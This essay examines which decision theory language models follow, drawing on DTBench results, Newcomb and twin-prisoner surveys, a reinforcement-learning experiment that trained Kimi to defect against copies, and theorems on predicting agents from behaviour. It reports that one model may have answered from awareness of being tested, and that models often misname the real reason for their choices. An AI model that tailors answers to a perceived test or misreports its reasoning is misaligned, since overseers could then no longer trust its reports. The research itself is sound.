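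These are the model's own conclusions about what FDT recommends, since no expert has labelled the questions for FDT. Anthropic also selected transcripts in which the model was already thinking about FDT, and FDT might have the most influence in those.

The results for Opus 4.7 are less tidy. Cooper examined 17 questions on which that model didn't always give EDT's answer, after leaving out some that were poor tests of attitude. Only two are questions where FDT disagrees with ordinary EDT in the way it does in XOR blackmail. One was unclear and one mentioned EDT by name. Cooper thinks EDT and FDT agree on the other 13, so a model that was simply following FDT would have given EDT's answer on those. One of the 13 is a disguised smoking lesion in which Cooper takes both theories to recommend the equivalent of smoking. Opus 4.7 chose the equivalent of abstaining, which Cooper counts as CDT's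 answer to this question, although CDT recommends smoking in the original problem.

The questions Cooper left out account for 16 more departures from EDT. In one, a programmer asks her AI assistant whether it has any concerns about a program, and the assistant notices that the program will produce an agent that behaves more as CDT prescribes. Asked whether the assistant must warn her, Opus 4.7 said no all four times. The scoring counts this as a CDT answer, though someone who rejects CDT could easily think the assistant doesn't have to warn her.

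### Models that one-box and smoke

In an informal survey in early 2026, seven leading models all chose one box when asked for their "personal" answer to Newcomb's problem. Four were American (Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2, Grok 4 and Gemini 3) and three were Chinese (Kimi K2.5, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2). Newer models have since replaced them all. In the smoking lesion problem, six said they would smoke, all very confidently except Kimi, and Qwen3-Max declined to give a personal answer.

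On the usual reading, only FDT gives both of these answers, and some of the models mentioned FDT by name. But EDT also gives both if the agent already knows about its own urge to smoke, so the answers don't rule out EDT.

It also doesn't show that the models applied any theory. Both puzzles are famous, and the people who write about them on LessWrong tend to one-box and to smoke. A model that had only learned to repeat their opinions would give the same two answers. This is less of a problem for DTBench, because most of its questions are original.

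The survey was also small, and each model usually got each question only once. The smoking question came in the same conversation as the others, so an earlier defense of one-boxing might have biased a model toward a consistent answer. Two of the models were accessed through an account that may have stored the user's preferences. Slight changes of wording also changed the models' stated confidence.

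A model that one-boxes because of EDT or FDT should also cooperate in the twin prisoner's dilemma, since both theories treat the twin much as they treat the predictor. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, an earlier informal test, reports pilot results suggesting that models cooperate with a twin less often than they one-box. If larger tests confirm this, some models handle the two problems differently despite their shared structure. They may treat it as doubtful that the twin will choose as they do. Their training data may also include a great deal about ordinary prisoner's dilemmas, where the textbook answer is to defect.

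### A prize of $1,001

Before its questions about smoking, the survey included one on whether the models would change their answer to Newcomb's problem if the opaque box could hold $1,001 instead of $1,000,000. It was included because the size of the prize can matter to an agent that is unsure which theory is right. With the usual prize and a perfect predictor, two-boxing costs $999,000 if EDT is right, while one-boxing costs $1,000 if CDT is right. An agent that weights these costs by its credence in each theory takes one box if it gives EDT more than a 0.1% chance of being right. With a prize of $1,001, the costs are $1 and $1,000, so the agent takes one box only if it is more than 99.9% sure of EDT.

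Qwen3-Max declined to answer here too. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both boxes. The other four still took one, though Gemini became much less confident. The survey's author took switching as a sign that a model hadn't been reasoning from principle, and considered Grok, which stayed with one box, more principled than DeepSeek.

The arithmetic suggests otherwise. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, EDT gives these values:

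- One box: 0.99 × 1,001 + 0.01 × 0 = 990.99
- Two boxes: 0.01 × 2,001 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 1,010.01

EDT itself therefore recommends both boxes. So does FDT, if the predictor runs the agent's procedure and garbles the result 1% of the time. The formula for network C in the earlier example gives the accuracy at which one box becomes better:

p > ½ + 1,000/(2 × 1,001) ≈ 0.9995

One-boxing yields more money on average only if the predictor is right more than about 99.95% of the time. DeepSeek assumed an accuracy of 99%, calculated this threshold and switched to taking both boxes. Given that assumption, its answers to both versions of the problem matched EDT's. Grok also calculated expected payoffs of roughly $990 for one box and $1,010 for two, but it still took one box, which none of the three theories recommends at those values.

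These answers don't establish that only DeepSeek follows EDT. The prompts never stated how accurate the predictor was, so each model had to supply a figure. Claude answered that one-boxing still wins because it would get $1,001 rather than $1,000. EDT recommends the same choice if the predictor is never wrong, so Claude and DeepSeek could be following the same rule with different credences. A model that switches might also be hedging between theories, as described above, rather than following EDT.

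The software that runs a language model usually picks each piece of text partly at random, so a model may be wrong to reason that, because it is a computer program, someone with a copy could predict it perfectly. If a model takes one box in 99 runs out of 100, a predictor who knows everything about the model except the random numbers can be right at most 99% of the time. Under EDT, such a model should take both boxes when the prize is $1,001.

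A better version of the test would state the predictor's accuracy and use a prize of $2,000, which puts EDT's threshold for one-boxing at 75%. Under EDT, taking one box is worth $1,600 and taking both is worth $1,400 if the accuracy is 80%, and these values are reversed if it is 70%. The $200 difference gives a model that follows EDT and maximizes money a clear reason to switch, while a model that has merely learned to one-box will keep taking one box.

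### How much depends on the prompt

The survey's unanimous result came from asking the question in one way. In a separate 2020 survey of professional philosophers, about 39%, the largest group, said they would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. A model trained on philosophers' writing could reasonably give their most common answer when the question seems to call for expert opinion.

In an informal test, telling models to ignore the consensus among philosophers and think about their own position changed their answers considerably, even for the most capable models. On Newcomb's problem, Claude Fable took both boxes by default but one box with the added instruction. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that Fable has a fixed answer to the problem that the prompt merely reveals.

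Fable's second answer may be deference rather than its real opinion. A user who tells a model to ignore the philosophers also hints at which answer she hopes for, so Fable may have switched from deferring to them to deferring to her. One could test this by telling the model to ignore what people on LessWrong think and seeing whether it goes back to two boxes.

Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?* describes a broader project by the philosopher David Freeborn, who gave a range of models the same 2020 survey that philosophers had taken. The models often agreed with one another on questions that divide philosophers. Freeborn warns against calling these answers beliefs, because models often play a role that the prompt suggests and may change their position when pressed. Agreement among seven models is weaker evidence than agreement among seven people who had thought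 about the question separately, because the models learned from much of the same text and may all be responding to the same cue.

Smaller changes of wording might also matter. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* raises the possibility that a model would answer differently depending on whether it is asked what it would do, what it should do, or which choice is rational. These are different questions, since many people who think it rational to take both boxes admit that they would be tempted to take only one.

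Further training can also change the answers. For example, Kimi K2.6 favoured CDT more after reinforcement learning, according to *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*.

### Which theory, if any, should we ascribe?

An interpretationist can compare the theories in her usual way, by counting the bits each needs to describe the model's choices. If we accept Mythos 5's own labels for the moment, FDT matches 100 of the choices in its 102 transcripts and EDT matches at most 92. Stating the number of exceptions takes 7 bits for either theory. Identifying them takes about 12 bits for FDT's two and 44 for EDT's ten. FDT is therefore the better description unless it takes over 32 bits more than EDT to state. It might, because nobody has a general method for working out which facts depend on a procedure's output, and a description that leaves this open doesn't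 predict much.

She should also say what range her description covers. "Mythos 5 mostly answers as FDT recommends on written problems, when it reasons at length" is well supported, but "Claude follows FDT" is not, because it would have to cover Opus 4.7's 13 departures from both theories and Fable's two answers to Newcomb's problem. She might do better with a description that isn't a decision theory, such as "it gives the answer it thinks the person asking would consider most sophisticated". This covers one-boxing and smoking, and it covers Fable's change of answer more naturally than EDT or FDT does. However, it can fit almost any answer unless she says in advance which answer that person would consider most sophisticated.

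If no description fits the model's answers well across all the prompts, an interpretationist has no reason to pick one. She can say that the model has no single decision theory, just as a person with no consistent taste in music has no favourite genre.

A realist needs to know what produced the answers, and the transcript about XOR blackmail shows why that is hard to determine. Mythos 5 worked through the theories, but it also recognised the problem, recalled that Yudkowsky and Soares thought refusing was correct, and inferred that the expected answer was no. Any of these could have produced its answer. If the model refused because it inferred that refusal was expected, it gave FDT's answer without following FDT. Anthropic acknowledges that the model's awareness of being tested may have influenced its answer.

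The realist therefore shouldn't conclude from a DTBench score that a model is evidential, or from a pair of answers that it follows FDT. She may still learn something from the effort results, because if the answers move towards EDT as the model reasons for longer, they probably don't come from a fixed reflex like network B's. But one model could contain several processes, and its answers could come from memory on famous puzzles, from calculation on unfamiliar ones, and from a guess about the user's wishes when the prompt offers a hint. There would then be facts about how the model chooses, but no fact that it follows a particular decision theory.

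## Do a model's choices and the theory it states change together?

If a single rule produces both a model's choices and its opinions about decision theory, training that changes the choices should change the opinions too. If the model learned to play games and to discuss philosophy separately, its opinions could stay the same. In 2026, researchers tested this by training Kimi K2.6, a language model from Moonshot AI, to defect against copies of itself and then asking it which decision theory was correct.

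### How the training worked

The experiment, described in *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, used reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's outputs and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The researchers wrote 32 prompts in which two instances of Kimi, with the same weights and prompt, each chose once whether to cooperate or defect, without communicating. Each got 1 point if both cooperated and nothing if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 2 points (10 in some prompts) and the cooperator lost 1.

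In one prompt, two market stalls can hold their prices or cut them. In another, the model must write a haiku, and any mention of a river counts as cooperation. The prompts avoided words such as "prisoner", "defect" and "twin", but Kimi reliably recognised the game.

At each of 70 training steps, Kimi answered every prompt 16 times. Each answer's score was the average number of points it would earn against the other 15. Training then made answers that scored above the average for those 16 more likely, and those that scored below it less likely.

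Suppose that 8 of the 16 answers cooperate and a lone defector gets 2 points. A cooperator meets 7 other cooperators and 8 defectors, while a defector meets 8 cooperators and 7 other defectors:

- Cooperator: (7 × 1 + 8 × (−1)) / 15 ≈ −0.07
- Defector: (8 × 2 + 7 × 0) / 15 ≈ 1.07

The group's average is 0.5, so cooperation becomes less likely and defection more likely. The same happens when nearly everyone cooperates. With 15 cooperators and one defector, each cooperator scores about 0.87 and the defector scores 2, so the cooperators are still below the average of about 0.94. In every mixed group, a defector scores about 1.13 more than a cooperator.

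With these payoffs, a group does best if all 16 answers cooperate, because each then scores 1, compared with 0 if all 16 defect. Training still pushes the average score down, because the method compares what each option earns against a given set of opponents, and defection always earns more. The falling average is therefore not a sign that the method is broken, as one reader of the experiment thought. All 16 answers come from the same weights, so they have the same probability of cooperating, but the scores show what happens when one answer changes and the others stay the same. CDT evaluates options in the same way.

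Another reader worked out what the method would do in a version of Newcomb's problem. The model takes one box with probability p, and its reward is 10p, minus 1 if it actually takes one box. When p is 0.9, the reward is 8 if the model takes one box and 9 if it takes both. Training therefore favours two-boxing, even though a model that never takes one box gets no reward.

In an earlier theoretical paper, *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied algorithms that learn how much reward to expect from each action. According to a summary in the comments on Redwood Research's blog, they proved that these algorithms can settle only on "ratifiable" policies. A policy is ratifiable if every action it might take is still the best one after the environment has responded to the policy. Defection is the only ratifiable policy against a copy, and two-boxing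 is the only one in Newcomb's problem. In some other problems, the algorithms never settle on a policy. Kimi's training used a different kind of algorithm but pushed in the same direction.

### What changed

Kimi's written reasoning changed along with its choices. At the first step, when reasoning about the market stalls, Kimi began by writing that slashing the price earns more whatever the other stall does. It then wrote that the other instance would reach the same conclusion as it did, and it held its price. At step 70, it again mentioned that the other instance was identical, but concluded that both would slash their prices.

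The researchers also asked Kimi 1,000 times for its favourite decision theory. It named CDT 3.4 times as often after training as before. Otherwise it mostly named FDT and related theories, and rarely EDT. For comparison, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose FDT in all 100 answers.

On DTBench's 130 attitude questions, 24 answers moved from EDT's option to CDT's and 2 moved the other way. The net change of 22 was about 32% of the answers that had matched only EDT. Of the 24 questions, only 3 were prisoner's dilemmas against copies, while 7 involved a predictor, 8 involved several parties, 3 were stag hunts (games in which cooperating is the better choice only if the other player cooperates too) and 3 were abstract.

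Questions that mentioned the LessWrong forum gave a more complicated picture:

| Question | Answer counted | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it irrational to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma? | yes | 0 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Does LessWrong recommend irrational behaviour in the twin prisoner's dilemma? | yes | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Given that LessWrong users prefer one-boxing by about nine to one, do you agree more with EDT or CDT? | CDT | 118 of 997 | 253 of 998 |
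| Are LessWrong users systematically overconfident? | yes | 80 of 100 | 58 of 100 |

The answers to the top two questions are hard to reconcile. Kimi's reasoning included the fact that LessWrong mostly recommends cooperation. If cooperating is irrational, LessWrong recommends something irrational. But when the question mentioned LessWrong, Kimi's reasoning concluded, as the forum mostly does, that cooperation is rational. The last row suggests that training didn't simply make Kimi more hostile to LessWrong.

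The researchers claim only to have shown that such an effect is possible. They chose a very simple setting that would produce it with few resources, and they think developers are very unlikely to train commercial models on games this close to the twin prisoner's dilemma. More ordinary multi-agent training might push towards CDT much more weakly, although there could be far more of it. Developers might also easily cancel the effect with other training. The researchers have no good estimate of its size in practice. Someone who helped to develop DTBench thinks that more capable models still lean towards EDT because companies haven't yet done much relevant training.

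### One rule, an association or separate habits?

Kimi may use one rule to choose and to judge theories, and training may have changed that rule. This would explain why the effect spread to predictors and abstract questions, which never came up in training. One reader had not expected rewarding defection to affect which theory a model endorses in the abstract. But about two-thirds of the answers that had matched only EDT did not change, so if Kimi has a single rule, it applies that rule unevenly.

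Kimi could also have learned to defect without changing its rule, because EDT sometimes recommends defecting against a copy. Let m be the probability that the copy makes the same choice. With the 2-point prize, cooperating is worth m − (1 − m) = 2m − 1 and defecting is worth 2(1 − m), so EDT recommends cooperating only if m is above 75%. An agent that is sure it either always or never cooperates can be certain its copy will match it, so it cooperates under EDT. An agent that considers every probability of cooperating equally likely should expect a match only two-thirds of the time, so it defects, because defecting is worth 0.67 and cooperating 0.33. An agent that knows its exact probability of cooperating also defects, because its choice gives it no new evidence about the copy.

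FDT may not require cooperation here either. One reader who generally prefers FDT thought it should probably recommend defection in this training set-up. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog suggested that a model could follow FDT throughout if it knew that its actions were evidence about its environment after training but not during it. Such a model would learn to defect in training and might still cooperate afterwards. But Kimi's benchmark answers changed outside the training games, so this can't fully explain the change in Kimi.

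The reader who expected FDT to recommend defection was still unsurprised by the shift towards CDT, because CDT provides the more straightforward argument for defecting and people generally associate CDT with defection. Kimi presumably learned this association from human-written text. Rewarding Kimi for defecting might have strengthened the association, so that it names CDT more often without evaluating options any differently. This could also explain the answers to the predictor questions, since two-boxing and defection usually appear in the same arguments. It could explain the LessWrong answers too, because mentioning the forum brings in a competing association with cooperation.

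Kimi may instead have several habits, which training changed by different amounts. It might have one for games with payoffs, one for questions about which theory is correct and one for questions about what a community believes. The two answers about irrationality fit this explanation well, but the benchmark results fit it less well, because the training games had little in common with the abstract questions. If the habits affect one another, this explanation is difficult to distinguish from an association.

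The association seems to fit the results best, but it predicts less than the claim that one rule changed, so it is easier to fit to results after the fact. An interpretationist would count the shift in Kimi's choices as real whichever explanation is correct, and would need to know how far it extends. For a realist, Kimi adopted CDT only if the way it evaluates options changed.

### Do models name the real reason for a choice?

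We can learn how Kimi chooses from its answers about decision theory only if models can report accurately on their own choices. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, tested a simple version of this ability. They gave models pairs of options, such as two drugs, and rated each option low, medium or high on four attributes (for the drugs, efficacy, adherence, safety and durability). Each option was better than the other on at least one attribute. The model picked an option and named the attribute that had mattered most.

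The study's themes were drugs, public policies and software. For each theme, Freedman and Toni used 400 problems to work out how a model made its choices and another 100 to test the result. They wrote four versions of every problem, varying the order of the options and attributes, and asked each version three times. They tested four small models, each in one setting with little or no reasoning and another with more.

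A model's choices on the 400 problems were used to estimate how much weight it gave to one level of each attribute. Suppose the weights are 1.5 for efficacy and 1 for safety. If drug A is two levels safer and drug B is one level more effective, safety adds 2 in favour of A and efficacy adds 1.5 in favour of B. These weights therefore predict that the model will choose A, mainly because A is safer, even though one level of efficacy has more weight than one level of safety.

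These estimates predicted 80.4% of the choices on the new problems, but the attribute that the model named matched the one the estimates identified only 61.0% of the time. Mismatches were more common when the top two attributes were nearly tied. They occurred in 42% of the quarter of cases nearest to a tie, compared with 11% of the quarter where one attribute was furthest ahead. The models didn't name attributes at random, though. When Freedman and Toni replaced a drug's durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of its packaging, models named the irrelevant one in at most 0.3% of cases.

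An estimate based on a model's past choices could be wrong about the reason for a new one. Freedman and Toni therefore took 314 cases in which the attribute identified by the estimates differed from the one the model named, and removed each from the prompt in turn. Removing the first changed the model's choice in 186 cases (59%). Removing the named attribute also changed the choice, but less often, in 113 cases (36%).

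Freedman and Toni connect these results to Eric Schwitzgebel's "superficialism" about belief, a view close to interpretationism. They conclude that the models have "superficial beliefs" about what matters, in a weak sense that applies only to decisions like these. If small models misidentify their main reason for choosing a drug this often, Kimi's stated preference for CDT is weak evidence of the calculation behind its choices. But a larger model may identify its own reasons more accurately, and naming an attribute is a different task from naming a decision theory.

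### Does similarity make models cooperate?

Researchers can also test a model without naming the theories, by changing a fact that matters under EDT but not under CDT. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* with nine models, including Kimi K2.6 without the extra training. The models played a prisoner's dilemma in which each player got 2 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 3 and the other player got 0. In the prompt, the researchers told each model to maximise its own points and stated how similar the other player's decision-making was to the model's, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. Each model answered ten times at each level.

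Many models treated the score s as the probability that the other player would copy their choice, and assumed the other player would otherwise defect. Cooperating is then worth 2s and defecting is worth 1, so an agent should cooperate under EDT when s is above 50%, but should defect under CDT whatever the value of s.

Six models came close to this EDT pattern: Kimi, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B. They always defected at 0% similarity, always cooperated at 100%, and first reached full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, as CDT recommends. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% similarity, in 70% of its answers, and went back to defecting as similarity rose further. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, mixed cooperation and defection throughout.

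Changing the payoffs tested this more strictly. Multiplying them all by 3 or 10 leaves EDT's threshold at 50%, and doing so made no real difference to the models' choices. When mutual cooperation was worth 5 or 10 points and the payoff for defecting against a cooperator rose correspondingly, the threshold fell to 20% or 10%. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then cooperated nearly every time at and above a level somewhere between 10% and 30%.

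These results are still compatible with CDT if the model has unusual values. In the original game, a player who cooperates gives up 1 point and gives the other player 2, whatever the other does. A causal agent that valued the other's points at s times its own would cooperate when 2s is more than 1, which again gives a threshold of 50%. Its thresholds in the other two games would again be 20% and 10%. Many animals show a similar pattern when they help close relatives more than distant ones. The models often wrote about maximising their own points and seldom about everyone's total, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

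Other results fit neither theory well. Kundu and colleagues told some models that the similarity score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which are unrelated to how anyone makes decisions. Only DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored such scores, and when the score was 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%. When the prompt gave the percentage of difference instead of similarity, Gemma cooperated only at 0% difference and Claude stopped cooperating altogether. An agent that followed EDT and understood both prompts would respond to them in the same way.

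Adding a third player also changed the results. In a game where three players decide whether to pay into a common pool, the same reasoning again gives a threshold of 50%. Gemini cooperated at high rates from 60% upwards, but DeepSeek and Gemma never cooperated more than 42% of the time. EDT therefore describes some of these models well in a two-player game with a stated similarity score, but less well when the wording or the number of players changes.

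### How to tell the explanations apart

Researchers could run the similarity test on the trained version of Kimi. If it now follows CDT, it should defect at every score, including 100%, and raising the payoff for mutual cooperation should not change that. If training only made it less confident that a copy would match its choice, it should cooperate again when the prompt states the probability of a match.

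This test can't distinguish CDT from a habit of defecting, because both predict defection. To tell them apart, the researchers need problems in which CDT recommends the more generous choice. They could adapt the smoking lesion by replacing smoking with sharing food, so that a gene that makes people share also tends to give them a disease. With the same numbers as in the smoking example, and no other evidence about the agent's genes, EDT recommends refusing to share and CDT recommends sharing.

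If training moved Kimi's rule towards CDT, it should share more often than before. If it learned to link CDT with selfish choices, it may refuse more often, while still naming CDT as the correct theory. If it learned separate habits, its answer would probably stay the same, because the problem looks nothing like the training games. The researchers should also check that Kimi knows what each theory recommends in this problem.

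Readers of the Kimi experiment proposed other tests. One was to explain in the prompt how the program calculates the reward. Another was to tell the trained model about its training and see whether it stops endorsing CDT. If it did, that would show its stated opinion is easy to change. Its choices might still stay the same, so researchers would need to measure both.

A realist would also want to examine Kimi's activations. Researchers could search for a change to them that makes Kimi cooperate in the market-stall game again, then apply the same change while it answers the benchmark questions. If its answers also moved back towards EDT, its choices and opinions would probably depend on some of the same internal states. To show that those states amount to a decision rule, the researchers would still have to find out how Kimi uses them to compare its options.

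## How far does past behaviour fix what a network will do in a new environment?

The experiments on Kimi and other models show what language models choose in the problems that researchers gave them. There are mathematical limits to what an observer can infer from such a record about a network's choices in a new environment. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives these limits for an observer who has unlimited data on what follows each decision in the training environment, knows the network's utility function, and knows that the network always maximises expected utility. Even this observer often can't rule out any of the network's options.

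### World models and grounding

Bellot and colleagues represent the network's beliefs about the world with a structural causal model. The model lists variables and gives each one a formula that computes its value from other variables and from hidden factors. The hidden factors have probabilities, so the model yields a probability for every combination of values. To find the effect of an intervention, one replaces a variable's formula with a fixed value and keeps the other formulas. For example, replacing the formula for blood pressure with the value "high" gives the probabilities for patients whose blood pressure a drug keeps high.

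The real environment also has a structural causal model, which may differ from the network's. A network is "grounded" in an environment if, for every decision it could take there, its world model gives the same probabilities for the results as the environment does. A grounded network's world model is therefore accurate about the results of each treatment in training, but it may be wrong about their causes. Bellot and colleagues think it might be reasonable to assume that a network is grounded in an environment if it was trained there by reinforcement learning.

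The set-up requires no claim about how the network actually works. It treats beliefs as a means of prediction, as Dennett does, so an interpretationist can accept all of it. For example, a bear that hibernates acts as if it believed that cold makes food scarce, and we can use that description to anticipate how the bear might respond to a warmer climate.

A network is "weakly predictable" in a new environment if at least one option would be a mistake under every world model that fits the training data. It is "strongly predictable" if that is true of every option except one. When there are only two options, the definitions are equivalent.

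### Two world models that fit the same data

In Bellot and colleagues' main example, a medical AI chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1. Patients come in five equally common types, which nobody can observe. After training, doctors consider using the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at "high". The table shows who recovers in training, and who would recover on the second drug under each of two world models.

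| Patient type | Blood pressure in training | Training: treatment 0 | Training: treatment 1 | World model I, second drug: treatment 0 | World model I, second drug: treatment 1 | World model II, second drug: treatment 0 | World model II, second drug: treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | high | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | low | no | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| 3 | low | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no |
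| 4 | high | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 5 | low | no | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| **Share who recover** | | **0.4** | **0.6** | **0.2** | **0.8** | **0.8** | **0.4** |

In training, 60% of patients recover on treatment 1 and 40% on treatment 0, so an AI with either world model chooses treatment 1. For patients on the second drug, an AI with world model I still chooses treatment 1 (0.8 against 0.2), but an AI with world model II switches to treatment 0 (0.8 against 0.4).

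The observer can't tell which world model the AI has. Patients of types 1 and 4 have high blood pressure anyway, so the second drug changes nothing for them, and the two world models agree about them. The models disagree only about types 2, 3 and 5, who never had high blood pressure in training, so the data don't show how these patients would respond to either treatment with high blood pressure.

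### How much the data rule out

The observer can still put limits on what the AI believes. Of all patients, 40% had high blood pressure in training. All of them recover on treatment 1 and half of them on treatment 0, which makes 0.4 and 0.2 of the whole population. Among the other 60%, the AI might expect everyone to recover on the second drug, or nobody. So it must expect a recovery rate between 0.4 and 1 for treatment 1, and between 0.2 and 0.8 for treatment 0. The worst cases for each treatment are:

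- Treatment 1 minus treatment 0: 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4
- Treatment 0 minus treatment 1: 0.2 − 1 = −0.8

She could rule out treatment 0 only if the first number were positive, and treatment 1 only if the second were. Both are negative, so the AI might choose either. The data still help, because without them both numbers would be −1. World model II reaches the first limit, −0.4, exactly, so no analysis of the same data could improve on it.

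The first theorem in the paper makes this general. Let z be the value that the intervention imposes, c what the network observes before choosing, and Y its utility on a scale from 0 to 1. The training data for an option d give three numbers: s_d is the probability that c and z occur together, m_d is the average utility when they do, and r_d is the probability that z does not occur. The observer can rule out an option d* if and only if some other option d satisfies

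m_d · s_d / (s_d + r_d) > (m_d* · s_d* + r_d*) / (s_d* + r_d*)

The left side is a lower bound on the expected utility of d in the new environment, and the right side is an upper bound on the expected utility of d* there. The two bounds differ because the data do not constrain anything in the cases that r covers. If the network observes nothing before choosing, both denominators equal 1 and the formula reduces to the calculation above.

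The condition is sometimes met. Suppose 90% of patients in training had high blood pressure, and 80% of these recovered on treatment 1 and 30% on treatment 0. With the second drug, the recovery rate would be at least 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 on treatment 1 and at most 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.37 on treatment 0, so the observer could be sure that the AI would choose treatment 1.

But this requires the event to have been common in training. If the treatments don't affect blood pressure, the condition holds only if more than half of the patients in training had high blood pressure, even if treatment 1 cured all of those patients and treatment 0 cured none. For an event that hardly ever happened in training, the worst case is close to −1, and the observer is hardly better off than someone with no data.

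### Stronger and weaker assumptions

The later sections of the paper change the assumptions one at a time. Some results for the medical AI are below, where −1 means that the data provide no information.

| Assumption | Treatment 1 minus treatment 0, at worst | Treatment 0 minus treatment 1, at worst |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is grounded and the second drug fixes blood pressure at high | −0.4 | −0.8 |
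| The same, but the AI's probabilities may be off by a total of 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The same as the first row, but the AI pursues its own notion of recovery, which includes at least 90% of real recoveries | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| No second drug, but 90% of the new patients have high blood pressure, for unknown reasons | −0.55 | −1 |
| Something that affects blood pressure will change, but nobody knows how | −1 | −1 |

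The last row holds for any data, so if the AI learns only that some part of its environment has changed, no record of its past choices rules out any option. The row above it gives limits that may be too cautious, because Bellot and colleagues did not show that any world model reaches them. They also consider an AI that notices only fairly large differences in utility. For such an AI, the observer can rule out an option only if the worst-case difference exceeds some positive threshold.

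More varied data help because, if the AI is grounded in several environments, the observer can use whichever of them give the tightest limits on its behaviour in the new one. The AI might be grounded in several environments if, for instance, researchers also ran experiments in which they set other variables.

Assumptions about causes can help even more. The example is so hard to predict because the hidden patient types influence both blood pressure and recovery. If there were no such common cause, and the AI believed this, it would expect everyone on the second drug to respond like the patients whose blood pressure was high anyway. Treatment 1 would cure all of them and treatment 0 half, so the AI would choose treatment 1. Bellot and colleagues show that the limits also narrow under a weaker assumption, that the common cause disappears once we hold some observed variable fixed.

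We cannot infer some of an AI's beliefs from its behaviour in training, whichever of these assumptions we make about the training data. For example, on one notion of fairness, a decision is fair if the person affected would have done equally well had she belonged to another group. The AI's behaviour in training is always compatible with it believing that its decisions are fair in this sense, but we can never infer from that behaviour that it believes they are even close to fair.

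One could also ask the AI what it would do, but Bellot and colleagues leave this evidence out because an AI's words may not match its later actions. They also acknowledge that their results may not apply to systems trained to follow certain rules whatever the expected utility, such as never taking an action that counts as harmful. Many current language models have had some training of this kind.

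### When the decision rule is unknown too

In all these results, the network picks the option with the highest expected utility given do(d) and what it observes, as CDT prescribes. The limits therefore apply to an observer who knows the network follows CDT and is uncertain only about its world model. An observer who doesn't know the decision rule faces the further problem that ordinary training gives her little evidence about it.

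EDT and CDT recommend the same option whenever P(o | a) equals P(o | do(a)) for every outcome and option. A lemma in Bellot and colleagues' appendix implies this holds in their training environment. If a network's choice depends only on its inputs, and perhaps private randomness, then once we know the inputs, the choice carries no further information about anything it doesn't affect.

This can be true even where correlation might be mistaken for causation. Suppose half of all patients are severely ill, and that treatment 1 raises the recovery rate from 20% to 40% for them and from 70% to 90% for everyone else. Doctors can see who is severely ill, and give treatment 1 to 80% of those patients and 20% of the others. In their records, 50% of patients recover on treatment 1 and 60% on treatment 0, so treatment 1 looks harmful.

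Now a network takes over from the doctors, and it can't see how ill anyone is. The mixture of patients is the same whichever treatment it chooses, so 65% recover with treatment 1 and 45% with treatment 0, which are also the figures for do(a). Under EDT, the network conditions on its own choice rather than on a doctor's, so an evidential network that knows how it chooses will pick treatment 1, as a causal one will. FDT gives the same answer, since nothing else in this environment depends on the network's decision procedure. Even a million correct choices here would therefore not show which theory the network follows.

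Evidential and causal decision theory can disagree when the environment contains a predictor or a copy of the agent. MacDermott and colleagues draw Newcomb's problem as a graph in which the agent's decision rule influences both her choice and the prediction. Conditioning on her choice, as evidential decision theory does, therefore gives her evidence about the prediction, but intervening on it, as causal decision theory does, gives her none, because the intervention cuts the choice's link to the rule. If she can see the prediction before choosing, her choice gives her no further evidence about it, and the two theories agree again.

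Suppose that a network has chosen between taking one box and taking both a million times in training, and that a fair coin always decided whether the opaque box was full. Under both EDT and CDT, taking one box is worth $500,000 and taking both is worth $501,000, so the network has always taken both. Then a predictor with 99% accuracy replaces the coin, and the network knows this. It now faces Newcomb's problem, so it switches to one box if it follows EDT and keeps taking both if it follows CDT. An observer who knew the network's utilities and its entire world model still couldn't say which it would do.

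What a network can learn about predictors also depends on the kind of data it is trained on. As MacDermott and colleagues point out, EDT needs only observations of similar agents facing the same problem. In records of earlier players, one-boxers would usually leave with the million. CDT needs the equivalent of a randomised trial, in which someone outside assigns choices in a way the predictor couldn't have foreseen. A network could therefore be well informed by one theory's standards but not by the other's.

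Researchers can distinguish between the decision theories by putting copies or predictors of the network into the training environment. But training on such cases may change how the network decides, as it seems to have done with Kimi.

### From competent behaviour to a causal model

Bellot and colleagues assume that the network has a world model, whereas other theorems derive this from the network's competence. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that an agent that copes well with a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. Their proof recovers the causal model from the points at which the agent switches from one decision to another.

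Suppose an agent earns a point for guessing correctly whether a machine is faulty, and it normally guesses "sound". An experimenter tells it that he has sabotaged each machine with probability p and left the rest alone. If a perfect agent switches to "faulty" once p exceeds 0.375, the chance of a fault at that point must be one half, so 0.375 + 0.625 × (natural rate) = 0.5, and the natural rate is 0.2. Other interventions reveal the direction of causation. If the experimenter heats the machines and the agent becomes more likely to guess "faulty", it is treating heat as a cause of faults and not just as a sign of them.

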